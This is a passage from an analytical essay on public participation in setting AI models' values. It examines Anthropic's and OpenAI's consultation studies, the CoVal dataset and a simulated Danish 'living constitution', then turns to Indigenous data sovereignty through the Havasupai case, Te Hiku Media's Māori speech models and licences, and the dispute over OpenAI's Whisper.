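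Leaving out divisive statements also doesn't settle the questions they raise. One of the researchers' starting statements put the common good ahead of individual preferences and rights, while another put personal responsibility and individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Neither got enough agreement across the groups to be included. Whether to send the woman to her aunt or to a lawyer is a similar disagreement. A chatbot trained on the public's constitution would still have to answer her, and its answer would depend on its pretraining, the ratings, or how it happened to read a principle about autonomy. The majority would not have imposed its view on her, but the developer would have kept most of its influence over the answer.

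The objection is therefore wrong about the voting rule but right about small minorities. It is also right that people who lose the vote, or never had one, must live with the result. Huang and colleagues report little polarisation. On a scale from 0, where everyone votes the same way, to 1, where votes for and against are equal, the median statement scored 0.25. They hope this means public participation could bridge partisan divides. It may also mean that people easily agree on general statements, as the researchers acknowledge elsewhere. The brother and sister could both vote for a respectful chatbot and still disagree about what respect for their father requires.

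### From public comments to OpenAI's rules

OpenAI avoided some of this vagueness by asking people about particular answers. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to read English but could write in their own language. Each person looked at 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably want different things from a model, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking.

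The company then had one of its models, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers by applying the Model Spec. Participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is hard to interpret because the Spec can be read in different ways, and another model might have ranked the answers differently. OpenAI adds that GPT-5 Thinking had already been trained on data about human preferences, which probably affected how it read the Spec. Some of the agreement may come from that training rather than the Spec's text. Even full agreement would show only that OpenAI had guessed well what these people wanted.

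The researchers used two methods to turn disagreements into proposed changes. In the first, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted new wording and tested whether it brought the rankings closer together. In the second, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, such as how participants would want a model to treat indirect signs of suicidal intent. But a researcher could not read every response if the company consulted a million people.

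OpenAI staff then reviewed the proposals against the company's safety policy, product changes already under way and risks that don't show up in a single conversation. The company adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or practicality. Such a review is reasonable, because someone ranking four answers about an election probably isn't thinking about what happens when a campaign uses the model to target millions of voters. But OpenAI also says that proposals to change rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy are less likely to succeed, so the public had the least influence over the rules that override all the others.

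OpenAI did not show participants the final proposals, and says it may have misinterpreted what they intended. It also lists legitimacy as a limitation, because people may find a process with many automated parts hard to interpret. This concern is mainly about perceived legitimacy. Explaining every step clearly might make people trust the process more, but OpenAI would still have chosen the participants, the prompts and the proposals it accepted.

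In August 2025, OpenAI said the changes it had adopted would appear in the next release of the Spec. It is hard to tell how much of them remains. In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised the document around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the revision also adjusted some default behaviour and removed much of the detailed style guidance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them philosophically and practically similar. Many of the earlier rules therefore probably survive in some form, but those the public prompted may not be among them. The 2025 study gave participants no right to be consulted before OpenAI rewrote or removed a change they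 had helped prompt.

### Recording why people disagree

The participants in OpenAI's study also explained what they wanted from an answer, and Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published these responses as a dataset in *CoVal*. For each prompt, participants rated six criteria, such as whether the answer should present both sides, from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). They could also write and rate their own criteria. After cleaning, the dataset had 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

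The full version keeps every usable criterion, including those that contradict each other. The core version keeps at most four for each prompt, chosen for high ratings and compatibility, and the researchers warn that it often reflects the dominant views among participants. One prompt was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. The full version includes one person's request that the answer explain the Islamic context and another's that it leave out moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it. The core version includes neither request, but it does include criteria for a neutral tone and a mention of gender equality.

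Even the full version gives less weight to unusual requests. An answer earns points for each criterion it meets, equal to

average rating × n^(1/4),

where n is the number of people who rated the criterion. (The researchers then divide the total by the highest achievable score.) Only its author rates a criterion that a participant has written. Suppose a woman from the valley writes that the chatbot should suggest a family mediator, and gives this a 10. An answer that does so earns 10 points. If 16 people give an average of 6 to a ready-made criterion about seeing a lawyer, meeting it earns 6 × 2 = 12 points. Her request counts for something, but she can't outweigh the lawyer however strongly she feels, since 10 is the highest rating.

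Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores on new answers, with 685 of the original participants and 297 new ones. Individual participants preferred the higher-scoring of two answers a little over 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The scores predicted the participants' combined ranking better, matching it for about three quarters of pairs. A developer that followed the scores would therefore please the group on average but still disappoint many of its members.

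CoVal's most useful feature for a community may be that it makes the reasons visible. A council that objected to a criterion could remove it and see whether a different model came out ahead. The researchers present the dataset mainly as a tool for diagnosis and research, and stress that the criteria are the participants' views, not OpenAI's. They did not ask participants to approve a rule, and OpenAI did not promise to follow the criteria.

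### Living constitutions and simulated citizens

All these projects consulted people once or twice and then stopped. Beltoft and colleagues propose a continuing process for models that a country builds for its own use, with Denmark as their example. Citizens would propose provisions and challenge existing ones, and a committee of developers and citizens would decide. To give people something to criticise, the first draft could draw on existing law, professional ethics and surveys of Danish values. The researchers think Anthropic has moved in the wrong direction. Its 2023 constitution borrowed from outside sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whereas the current one relies on the company's own arguments, which in their view weakens its connection with Claude's users.

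Nobody has yet tried the full process with real people. Beltoft and colleagues tested it on simulated agents that propose, challenge and vote with fixed probabilities. Each run had 1,000 simulated citizens and a committee of 50. In the standard version, developers held half of the committee seats and the program filled the rest by lot from the citizens. Each proposal had a hidden label, harmful or not harmful. Honest committee members judged the label correctly 85% of the time, while hostile ones voted for harmful proposals 95% of the time.

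A run passed if at least 90% of the provisions in the final constitution were harmless. When hostile citizens tried to get harmful provisions adopted, at least 95% of runs passed as long as no more than 55% of citizens were hostile. When they instead flooded the committee with false claims of disagreement, which mostly caused delay, the limit was 80%. Even with no hostile citizens, the average run ended with 465 items waiting for a decision, because the committee could handle only 20 per round.

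The result depended heavily on how many seats developers had. With at least three quarters of citizens hostile, the median share of harmless provisions was zero when developers had a quarter of the seats, 58% when they had half and 100% when they had three quarters. A proposal needs 25 votes to pass, and the probability of voting for a harmful one is 0.15 for a developer and 0.95 for a hostile citizen. With 25 developers and 25 hostile citizens, a harmful proposal would get an average of 27.5 votes, so it would usually pass. With 38 developers and 12 hostile citizens, the average would be only about 17.

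But the simulation treated every developer as honest. If it had treated them as hostile, giving them more seats would have made the constitution worse, and by the same calculation citizens would have needed the majority. The simulation therefore assumes an answer to one of the main points in dispute, which is whether a company's employees are safer guardians than the public. It also assumes that each proposal is objectively harmful or harmless. That may be reasonable for a provision about helping people make weapons, but not for a rule that the chatbot should mention lawyers before mediators, on which honest committee members would disagree.

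The simulation is still useful for finding practical weaknesses, such as the queue. It cannot show whether Danes would take part, understand the proposals, or accept a decision they had opposed.

### How much power participants had

Sherry Arnstein's "A Ladder of Citizen Participation" (1969), a classic article on urban planning, ranks forms of participation by how much power they actually give citizens. The lowest level is nonparticipation, in which officials stage an event to win support for something they have already decided. The middle level is what Arnstein called tokenism, in which officials inform or consult people but can ignore what they say. The highest rung of tokenism is placation, where citizens may sit on a committee but the authorities can outvote them. The top level is citizen power, which ranges from partnership to full control. Beltoft and colleagues use the ladder to classify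 public processes for writing a constitution.

| Process | What people did | Who had the final say | Rung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Wrote statements and voted on them | Researchers over the text, Anthropic over its use | Consultation |
| OpenAI | Ranked answers and gave reasons | OpenAI's internal review | Consultation |
| Hitzig and colleagues | Wrote and rated criteria | OpenAI, if it uses them at all | Consultation |
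| Beltoft and colleagues (proposal) | Would propose and challenge provisions | A joint committee | Placation or partnership, depending on the seats |

Anthropic's experiment is the hardest to classify because it gave participants more power than OpenAI's did, but only over an experimental model. Once the researchers had fixed the rules, the votes largely determined which statements went into the constitution. Caputo cites an October 2023 report in the *New York Times* that Claude still had the constitution Anthropic had written. The company remained free to decide whether any of the participants' work would reach its customers.

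The term "tokenism" need not be an accusation, since Beltoft and colleagues place the citizens' comments in their own scheme at that level and rely on the committee to supply the power. Consultation can reveal problems that a company's staff would never have noticed, and the public's emphasis on disability seems to have been useful. But a developer misleads people when it describes consultation as something more. OpenAI says it wants AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape", and its study did let people help, but people can help shape a set of rules without having the power to stop any of them.

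A small project in Montréal gave people something closer to a veto. In *Prompt Commons*, Mushkani (2025) worked with local groups, including organisations for older people, immigrants and people with disabilities. Participants wrote 443 prompts about the city's streets and public spaces. Such prompts steer a model when someone uses it but do not change its training. In one version, representative organisations could flag an output as harmful, and the prompt behind it would be suspended until a review. On a seven-point scale, average satisfaction among six groups rose from 4.35 with a single-author prompt to 5.48 with the veto. The veto also appeared to get harmful outputs fixed faster, but that test used an invented log of incidents.

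Mushkani's scheme also lets authors withdraw their prompts in protest, which he calls a prompt strike. This gives contributors some control over the model's behaviour, because the model uses the prompts each time it responds and a withdrawal takes effect at once. When a community withdraws its recordings, by contrast, any effect depends on the model being retrained. But under the proposed rules the city would recognise the prompt collection only as an advisory asset, so officials could go back to writing prompts themselves.

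### Members of a public and contributors of data

Anthropic recruited US adults, and OpenAI recruited residents of 19 countries. Many participants had probably written something online that ended up in a training set, but the companies did not choose them for that reason. The studies would have run the same way whether or not the writers in the pretraining data had consented to the use of their work, so any authority the results have does not come from that consent.

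The participants were nevertheless in a better position to confer authority than people who only contribute data, because they knew they were choosing between ways for a model to behave and could express a view on each. But the experiments did not meet Coyne's other condition, because the developers had not agreed to be bound by the results. The participants also spoke only for themselves. A person in Kenya who ranked 20 sets of answers for OpenAI had no mandate from other Kenyans.

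A small community that would be outvoted on Abiri's national constitution might be missing from a national sample. If 2,000 people in a country of 20 million speak the valley's language, a random sample of 1,000 has about a one in ten chance of including any of them.

The valley could run its own process. Huang and colleagues recommend that communities with little experience of AI get more teaching about what the systems can do, more time to deliberate, and a procedure adapted to their language and customs. The organisers could invite users and their co-heirs as well as the people on the recordings. With only a few thousand people to consult, they would not need to draw a sample. They could show participants how the chatbot answers real questions about land before the vote, then bring the final wording back for approval. If the developer had promised not to release a version without that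 approval, the participants would have real power over the chatbot's values.

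## Indigenous data sovereignty in practice

A small community that runs its own consultation still depends on the developer to honour the result. The movement for Indigenous data sovereignty objects to that dependence. Its members hold that Indigenous peoples have a right to govern data about or from their people, lands and knowledge, and that consenting to a particular use is only one way to exercise that right. Some Māori organisations have also built their own AI models, which are examples of the idea in practice.

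### A right that exists before anyone asks

The phrase "data sovereignty" comes from cloud computing, where it means that data fall under the law of the country that houses the servers. *Indigenous-led futures in Artificial Intelligence* (Sapignoli and Hudson, 2026) recounts how Indigenous scholars adopted the phrase to mean that data should follow the laws and protocols of the Indigenous nation they come from, wherever the servers are. The movement's first workshop, in 2015, brought together people from Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the United States. Ten years later, about 300 people attended a conference in Canberra.

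Data sovereignty differs from consent. A country has power over mining before it grants a mining permit, and it can use that power afterwards to inspect the mine or close it. Advocates see a people's agreement to a data project in the same way. In *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, Kukutai (2024) stresses that the right belongs to the people as a group. Individual rights offer little protection against companies that can draw conclusions about whole groups. Ruckstuhl compares the taking of data to the taking of land. Colonial powers treated Indigenous land as belonging to nobody, and she sees the same assumption when outsiders take Indigenous data without asking.

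An early set of principles is OCAP, which First Nations in Canada began to develop in 1998 in connection with a health survey. The letters stand for:

- ownership: a First Nation collectively owns information about itself, much as a person owns information about herself;
- control: it has a say over every stage of research that affects it;
- access: it can see and use information about itself, whoever holds it;
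- possession: it physically holds the data, which makes the other three easier to enforce.

The CARE principles, which Hudson helped write, came out of a 2018 workshop in Botswana. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Under these principles, data projects should benefit the people concerned, and those people should govern the data. Researchers should be able to show how their work supports the people's self-determination, and should consider possible harm from both present and future uses. The principles complement an older set called FAIR, under which scientists should make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. FAIR makes data easier to share but does not address who should benefit from the data or decide how it is used.

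The usual standard for a single decision is free, prior and informed consent, which means that a people decides collectively, without pressure, before a project begins and with an understanding of what it involves. Under the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007, states should seek this consent through a people's own representative institutions, for example before approving a mine on its land or passing a law that affects it. Governments and Indigenous organisations still disagree about whether this gives a people a veto. The four countries represented at the 2015 workshop all voted against the declaration, though each later endorsed it. The declaration supports Indigenous rights but creates no direct way to enforce them (University of Waikato, 2024).

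The declaration does not mention AI training. Its closest provision, Article 31, recognises a right to "maintain, control, protect and develop" traditional knowledge, oral traditions and literatures. A people exercises this right over time, whereas it can give consent on a single occasion. The Māori data sovereignty principles in *Respectful Handling of Data* link consent to ongoing governance. They call for free, prior and informed consent to the use of all data from or about Māori, and say stronger governance should compensate where consent is less well defined. This is sensible advice for AI because people who contribute recordings can rarely foresee what a model will learn from them.

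### The Havasupai blood samples

A dispute in Arizona shows why a people might want more than signed consent forms. In 1990, researchers from Arizona State University began taking blood from members of the Havasupai Tribe, who live in the Grand Canyon and had a very high rate of diabetes. Members gave blood hoping to learn why. The form they signed was broader and allowed research into the causes of "behavioral/medical disorders". Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the migration of the tribe's ancestors from Asia, though the Havasupai's own account is that they originated in the canyon.

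Carletta Tilousi, a member of the tribe, learned of the other research in 2003, when she attended a doctoral student's presentation at the university. The tribe banned the university's employees from its reservation and sued, as did some of its members. In 2010 the university's governing board agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members and return the samples. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether the consent covered the later studies.

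On Manson's account, the later studies probably fell outside the scope of the consent, because people meant to permit research on diabetes. On Dougherty's account, the wording of the form counts in the researchers' favour, but the researchers knew what they had told people and could easily have gone back to ask. The migration study is hard to defend on either account, since descent from Asian migrants is not a disorder.

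Better consent forms would not have solved the whole problem. Even if everyone who gave blood had agreed to the migration study, its findings would still have concerned the ancestry of members who gave none, which is the kind of effect on third parties that Viljoen describes. A tribal government can consider those members when it decides whether to admit researchers, and it can keep supervising the researchers' work afterward. The university could return the blood, but people who had read the published papers would still know the findings. A community that withdraws its recordings after a model has been trained on them is in a similar position.

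### How Te Hiku Media built its speech models

Te Hiku Media, the Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, belongs to five iwi (tribes): Ngāti Kurī, Te Aupōuri, Ngāi Takoto, Te Rarawa and Ngāti Kahu. It has recorded speakers of Māori since 1990. Its account, *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022), describes a meeting on 30 May 2013 at which elders and other native speakers passed two resolutions that set the station's digital direction. Its mission became to nurture the Māori spoken in the Far North and pass it on.

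In *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, an article for the chip maker NVIDIA, Lee reports that the elders wanted the recordings online for community members instead of on cassettes in boxes. The large video platforms would have required Te Hiku to sign over some rights in the material, so it built its own platform. The archive was hard to search without transcripts, and transcribing thousands of hours by hand was too slow, so in 2016 Te Hiku began work on transcription software.

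Te Hiku's staff first explained the project to elders and asked for their support. Elders came to the station and read phrases aloud, but training the model required many more voices, including those of children and people who had learned Māori as a second language. So Te Hiku ran a public campaign. According to MIT Technology Review's *A new vision of artificial intelligence for the people* (2022), roughly 2,500 people made some 200,000 recordings in ten days, totaling 310 hours of speech. Te Hiku promised contributors that it would act as kaitiaki, or guardian: "We look after it, but you still own your audio."

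This is about as good as consent to data use gets, because people knew what they were recording, why, and which organisation would keep it. But this kind of consent doesn't cover all of Te Hiku's recordings. Its archive includes about 1,000 hours of native speakers, some born in the late nineteenth century, who could not have agreed to have their voices used to train a speech model. If Te Hiku may use their voices, it is because their descendants have a standing right to govern the recordings and have entrusted that work to an organisation they control.

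### Deciding when a model is ready

Engineers usually judge transcription by its word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N,

where S is the number of words the model gets wrong, D the number it leaves out, I the number it adds, and N the number of words actually spoken. Ten mistakes in 100 words give a rate of 10%. Lee reports that Te Hiku's model transcribes Māori with 92% accuracy and mixed Māori and English with 82%. In *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies*, Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024), who work at Te Hiku, report that the error rate on their own test fell from 27% to 10% while the training material grew from about 400 hours to 5,000.

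Even when a new model has a lower error rate, Te Hiku has two or three language specialists read its transcripts before releasing it. If they think the model is not ready, it goes back for more work. One new version scored better overall but had trouble with the northern dialect, whose speakers often pronounce "wh" as "h". Earlier versions had correctly transcribed the spoken "hakamua" as "whakamua" (forward), but the new one sometimes produced "haka mua", which is gibberish. It also confused two common words, "ko" and "kua", though either was grammatical in those sentences.

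The specialists would have accepted the second problem for the time being, but not the first. Leoni and colleagues call correct handling of the dialect "non-negotiable", because Te Hiku is accountable to the five iwi whose dialect it is. The team suspected that adding 930 hours of English had worsened the model's handling of the northern "h". They added about 90 hours of regionally varied speech from the public campaign and more than 500 hours of synthetic speech that switched between the two languages. This solved the problem, and the specialists approved the release.

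The test reflects a choice about what the language should become. *Fit for our purpose, not yours* (Duncan, Leoni and colleagues) describes how Te Hiku built the test from the speech of 37 people and gave priority to one section, Native Sound. That section uses four speakers born before 1930, who learned Māori at home with little influence from English. As the model improved on their speech, it got slightly worse on younger first-language speakers and on people who mix Māori with English. Te Hiku accepted this because the community's priority was to restore the older sound.

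A teenager who switches languages mid-sentence might prefer software that understands her rather than her great-grandmother. But the people who chose knew what they were giving up, and they worked for an organisation that answers to the tribes. The council that licensed its recordings for a chatbot had no comparable power over the chatbot's values after it signed.

### The terms of the Kaitiakitanga licence

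Te Hiku controls other people's use of its work through a family of Kaitiakitanga licences, named after the Māori principle of guardianship. One of them, Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, covers the interface through which outside software can use its models. Kukutai lists the uses it prohibits. The main terms are these:

| Subject | What the licence provides |
|---|---|
| What it protects | The data, models derived from the data, and tools made from either |
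| Who may have access | People whose intentions fit Māori customs and values |
| Who is guardian of the tools | Te Hiku, permanently |
| Prohibited uses | Surveillance, tracking, building collections of Māori text or speech, mining Māori data, and anything contrary to Māori data sovereignty principles |
| Data that users send in | Whoever sent the data remains their guardian, and may let Te Hiku use them to improve the service if the customs attached to the data allow it |
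| Later changes | The licence is a "work in progress" and will evolve |

Anyone who wants access to the interface must sign a legally binding agreement not to use it for the prohibited purposes. According to the licence, Te Hiku does not give everything away because most Indigenous people lack the equipment and money to take advantage of free tools, so others would benefit first. *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* adds that any benefit from the data should flow back to their source.

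Covering derived models is important because a company that has trained a model no longer needs the recordings, so a licence that covered only recordings would then lose most of its force. Te Hiku Media's *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License*, for its transcription service, goes further and forbids using the service to build Māori datasets or language models. Otherwise a company could have Kaituhi transcribe thousands of hours of Māori radio and train a rival model on the transcripts without using Te Hiku's archive.

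Te Hiku Media has separate terms for ordinary contributors. Under its licence for Rongo, a pronunciation app, recordings stay on the user's phone unless she chooses to share them. If she does, she makes Te Hiku the guardian of the recordings and the scores the app gave her. Te Hiku may then use them to improve its models and for Māori-led pronunciation research, but only for purposes that fit the licence's values and support the language.

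The licences give Te Hiku wide discretion. It decides whether someone's intentions fit Māori values, and the transcription licence will evolve "as we see fit". Klaassen and Schroeder object to Anthropic having much the same combination of powers over its constitution. Unlike Anthropic, Te Hiku belongs to five iwi, and trustees represent them. An iwi member who thinks Te Hiku has misused its discretion can complain to people with power over the organisation. A contributor from another part of the country cannot, even though her recordings are in the same model.

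### The dispute over Whisper

In September 2022, OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model that anyone could download. *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023) reports that the company trained it on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours of Māori. The Māori audio was about 0.2% of the total, but more than four times as much as Te Hiku had collected in its campaign.

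Four members of Te Hiku's team responded with an essay, *OpenAI’s Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). In a passage quoted by Willison (2023), they ask where the developers of such models got their Indigenous data, who gave them access, and who gave them the right to make something from the data and release it to the world. Peter-Lucas Jones, Te Hiku's chief executive, told Chandran that companies were scraping data with little regard for bias or intellectual property. OpenAI did not respond to her request for comment.

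Te Hiku also objects to the quality of outsiders' work. Jones argues in Scoop (2024) that companies such as OpenAI and Google evidently don't involve proficient speakers, who would never have let them release tools with such bad pronunciation. Duncan and colleagues found similar problems in FLEURS, a test that researchers use to compare speech models in many languages. Its Māori sentences were translated from Wikipedia articles and contain beginners' grammar mistakes. Only four people read them aloud, and two pronounced Māori poorly. As Te Hiku's model got better at recognising native speakers, it got worse on FLEURS, so a developer who relied on that test might conclude that the model was deteriorating.

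OpenAI could have obtained permission, or hired excellent speakers to keep the model from mangling the language, and still faced the other objection. Neither step would meet Jones's further objection. "Ultimately, it is up to Māori to decide whether Siri should speak Māori," he told Chandran. He wants Māori to decide whether such a product should exist and what it is for, as well as what goes into it.

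Te Hiku's licence did not help here, because a contract binds only those who sign it, and OpenAI had taken its audio from the web. Kukutai notes that New Zealand has no Māori data sovereignty law and that its Privacy Act does not recognise collective privacy. The release would also be very hard to undo. In *Māori language governance & removal*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the user mmitchell proposed retraining every version of Whisper without Māori. The reply pointed out that the request was on the page of an English-only version. Even if OpenAI had retrained the other versions, it could not have recalled the copies people had already downloaded.

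### A voice with three guardians

Te Taka Keegan, a computer scientist at the University of Waikato, and his student Kingsley Eng have made a synthetic voice that reads Māori text aloud in the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect. The University of Waikato's *A voice for the future* (2025) reports that Google paid for the work with an unrestricted gift, and that other iwi will be able to use the project as a template. Sixty-eight fluent speakers, including relatives of the woman who recorded the training sentences, tried to tell her voice from the synthetic one. They were right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Te Ao Māori News' *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Māori-led ‘sovereign AI’* (February 2026) described the voice as close to public release.

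The speaker agreed to the recordings and was paid. Keegan doesn't think this settles the matter, though it might have under ordinary intellectual property law. In 1News' *What is real?* (2025), he says the question should be who the guardian of the voice is, not who owns it. Because she speaks as people from her region speak, he thinks her family, her hapū (clan) and her iwi all have a say. He has been discussing with three iwi, Waikato, Maniapoto and Raukawa, how to protect the voice for her children and later generations. In May 2026 those discussions were still going on, and he wanted the iwi, not the university, to be the guardians.

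The people involved here treat individual consent as necessary but not sufficient. The speaker can permit the use of her own recordings, but on Keegan's view she cannot decide alone what a voice that sounds like her whole region may be used for. The order of events is less satisfactory. The university team has already built the voice and is only now settling its guardianship, so the three iwi are deciding about something that already exists. They can still refuse to release it, an option no one had with Whisper.

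1News also mentions that, besides reading out text, the tool can take a spoken question, pass it through other systems, including AI, and read out the answer. This matters for questions about values because the iwi may control the voice while a model from elsewhere supplies the words. If the woman with her father's land asked such a tool for advice, she might hear a foreign company's view of family quarrels in her grandmother's accent. Her good reasons for trusting the pronunciation would not justify trusting the advice.

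Keegan complains that chatbots give one answer where Māori are comfortable with several. Some iwi, for example, mark the new year by Matariki (the Pleiades) and others by the star Puanga, but he expects a chatbot to give only one. He describes control over AI tools' output in Māori as the next step.

### What Indigenous technologists asked for in 2026

Many recent statements go well beyond asking for consent. Sapignoli and Hudson report that participants at a 2026 Global Indigenous Data Alliance meeting on AI in Mexico City called for more Indigenous participation in AI and more Indigenous-led applications. In June, *Indigenous storage network offers Māori online data sovereignty* (Mathieson, 2026) described a planned network on which Māori organisations could store their data independently of government sites. Te Kāhui Raraunga, the body behind the network, works for a group of iwi leaders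 and had earlier published a framework for protecting Māori data in AI, which it urged government agencies to adopt. Its lead technician, Kirikowhai Mikaere, said in *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data* (RNZ, 2025) that sovereignty is "really not about restriction" but about making New Zealand distinctive in a global market.

In late November, the Māori technologist Amber Craig ran a workshop at the Indigenous Tech Summit that compared data collection to the surveying and seizure of land. In *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge*, Hill (2026) quotes her warning that companies will take Māori data abroad and sell it back, promising to tell Māori about their own knowledge and ancestry. Craig's community at Papawai Marae is looking for ways to recover data already taken about its land and water, and to host it on its own land.

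Her warning is about authority as well as money. A model that explains a people's genealogy to its own members is taking over work that elders used to do. Paying for the training data would not change that. Storing data locally would help with future collection, but it would not affect what existing models have learned. These proposals therefore need to be combined with some control over the models themselves. *Māori Data Sovereignty in AI Development*, a report from the University of Waikato, explicitly calls for any model engaging with Māori to be accountable to Māori communities for its design, governance and application as well as its use of data.

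### Where the claim to authority is strongest

Within the Far North, Te Hiku comes close to the kind of community control its defenders describe. Many of the people who speak on its recordings, use its tools and elect or appoint its overseers belong to the same five iwi. Their control continues after training, when specialists decide whether a new version is good enough. The five iwi can reasonably claim authority over how their tools treat their language, and an outsider who disliked the older pronunciation would have no standing to overrule them.

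An iwi's authority to decide how a speech tool for its members should sound does not depend on having recordings. An iwi whose archive had burned down would have just as good a claim. Advocates would agree, since they hold that a people has this right by virtue of being a people. In New Zealand they can also appeal to the Treaty of Waitangi of 1840, which upholds Māori authority over taonga (treasures), and the law counts the Māori language as one of these. Te Hiku's archive still matters a great deal, because it provides the practical means to build good tools.

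The people who contributed recordings also only partly overlap with those who govern them. People from around New Zealand took part in the ten-day campaign, while the organisation belongs to five iwi in one region. According to Duncan and colleagues, about 71,000 people speak Māori very well and another 190,000 or so can hold a conversation. Most of these possible users have no vote in the Far North organisation. The researchers acknowledge that their test favours the northern dialect and plan to include more of the other dialects. Keegan suggests that each iwi make its own voice, which would bring speakers and governors closer together but would be hard for a small iwi with few recordings.

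### Speech, advice and disagreement

A speech tool raises fewer contested questions than a chatbot. Almost every fluent speaker can see that "haka mua" is wrong. In Coyne's terms, the community's usage sets the standard, so its language specialists are the right people to apply it. But two elders with perfect Māori might give a woman opposite advice about whether to sue her brother, and neither would be making a mistake about the language.

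An advocate could fairly reply that the choice between older and younger speakers was already a choice about values, and that Te Hiku made it competently. Elders and younger people could review a chatbot in the same way, reading its advice before each release and sending back versions they found unacceptable. Leoni and colleagues show that such a veto can work in a small team, and that engineers can often fix what the specialists reject. The process would probably be slower for family advice, because the reviewers would first have to agree on what counts as a failure.

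Agreement may be hard to reach because, according to The Spinoff, there are more than 100 iwi, each with its own dialect and body of knowledge. Attitudes to AI differ too. Sapignoli and Hudson describe a group at the 2025 national festival of Māori performing arts that warned of AI's dangers in a haka partly composed with ChatGPT. The group's leader called the technology a taonga or perhaps a taniwha, a powerful and sometimes dangerous being. Te Hiku has turned down several companies that wanted to commercialise its data, while Keegan accepted money from Google on terms he considered safe.

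Customs also affect whose voices end up in the data. Te Hiku built its test of mixed Māori and English from recordings of community meetings, where men do most of the speaking. The test has ten male voices and three female ones, which the team openly attributes to the material available. This imbalance might lead a speech tool to make a few more errors with women's speech. A chatbot that learned to give advice about inheritance from the same meetings could learn mainly men's views on what daughters should receive.

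Advocates can reply that disagreement is normal in any self-governing people. New Zealand keeps its right to make laws when its voters disagree, so it would be unfair to demand unanimity only of Māori. They can add that a company's model is seldom a neutral alternative, because it has its own biases, which Māori women have even less power to correct. The reply is right that outsiders cannot use a people's divisions as an excuse to decide for it, but it does not help a dissenting member unless she has some way to object. A model could present both views on questions like the new year, but a chatbot that has to make a first suggestion about inherited land cannot always avoid taking sides.

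### Members who live elsewhere

*He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* reports that 84% of the five iwi's members live outside the Far North. Te Hiku's online archive exists partly for them, and a member in Auckland can listen to her great-uncle's interviews on her phone. But access to the recordings does not by itself give her a say in what happens to them. She may find it hard to influence a decision that elders make at a meeting in the north, particularly if nobody tells her about it in time.

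Iwi membership depends on descent, so members do not lose it by moving, and an iwi can let them vote from anywhere. An iwi can therefore represent a scattered people better than a town council could. Kukutai notes that the vast majority of Māori report at least one tribal affiliation in the census. Those who do not may have no one who can speak for them, though a model that describes Māori customs affects them too. For people with several affiliations, their iwi might decide differently about the same recordings.

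Michael Running Wolf, a Native American AI ethicist, told Chandran that federally recognised tribes in the United States can restrict data collection on their reservations, but not beyond them. A company could record a tribe's speakers in a nearby city without asking the tribal government. Even if each speaker consented, as the Havasupai blood donors did, the tribe would have no say in what the company did with the recordings. Running Wolf suggests a data cooperative, which could pay communities for their data and speed up research. Like a licence, though, a cooperative could do little about a company that collected its data elsewhere.

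### Authority over models that others use

The hardest case is a general model such as ChatGPT, which answers questions in Māori but serves people all over the world. Five iwi can decide how their transcription software works because it mostly affects them. It would be strange if they could also decide how a general model answers a Lisbon family's question about a will, even if their recordings were in its training data. That family has a claim to govern itself too. Self-determination, the principle behind Indigenous data sovereignty, therefore counts against letting any one people set the values of a model used around the world.

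Many advocates ask for less than that. Jones wants communities to decide whether their data should be used and for what, and *Māori Data Sovereignty in AI Development* limits its demand to models that engage with the Māori language. The claim is strongest over what a model presents as Māori custom, how it handles sacred or restricted knowledge, and whether it speaks the language well enough to be sold. A company could accept Māori authority over these matters and still decide everything else itself. The boundary would still be disputed. For example, if a Māori woman asks a model in Māori about her father's land, the answer involves both custom and general legal advice, and an iwi to which she and the rest of her family belonged would have a good claim to shape it.

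A people can also build its own chatbot, but it still depends on outsiders. Te Hiku trained its speech model from scratch on its own data. With about 120 million parameters, the model was small enough to train on the eight NVIDIA chips that Lee mentions. A large language model needs far more chips and data. According to *Māori Data Sovereignty in AI Development*, Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,000 NVIDIA chips of a newer type and more than 15 trillion tokens of text. The Waikato researchers could not train anything comparable, so they ran and adapted models that companies had already made.

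Some of the values probably came with those models. The researchers also lacked good sample questions and answers in Māori, so for one chatbot they translated part of Alpaca with Google Translate. Alpaca is the machine-written collection that shifted models' opinions in *Value Drifts*. A model can run on a computer in Hamilton, under Māori control, and still learn how to answer from translated text that a language model wrote in English. When the researchers asked their chatbot about the Kīngitanga, the Māori King movement, it replied with something about a "King's Crown".

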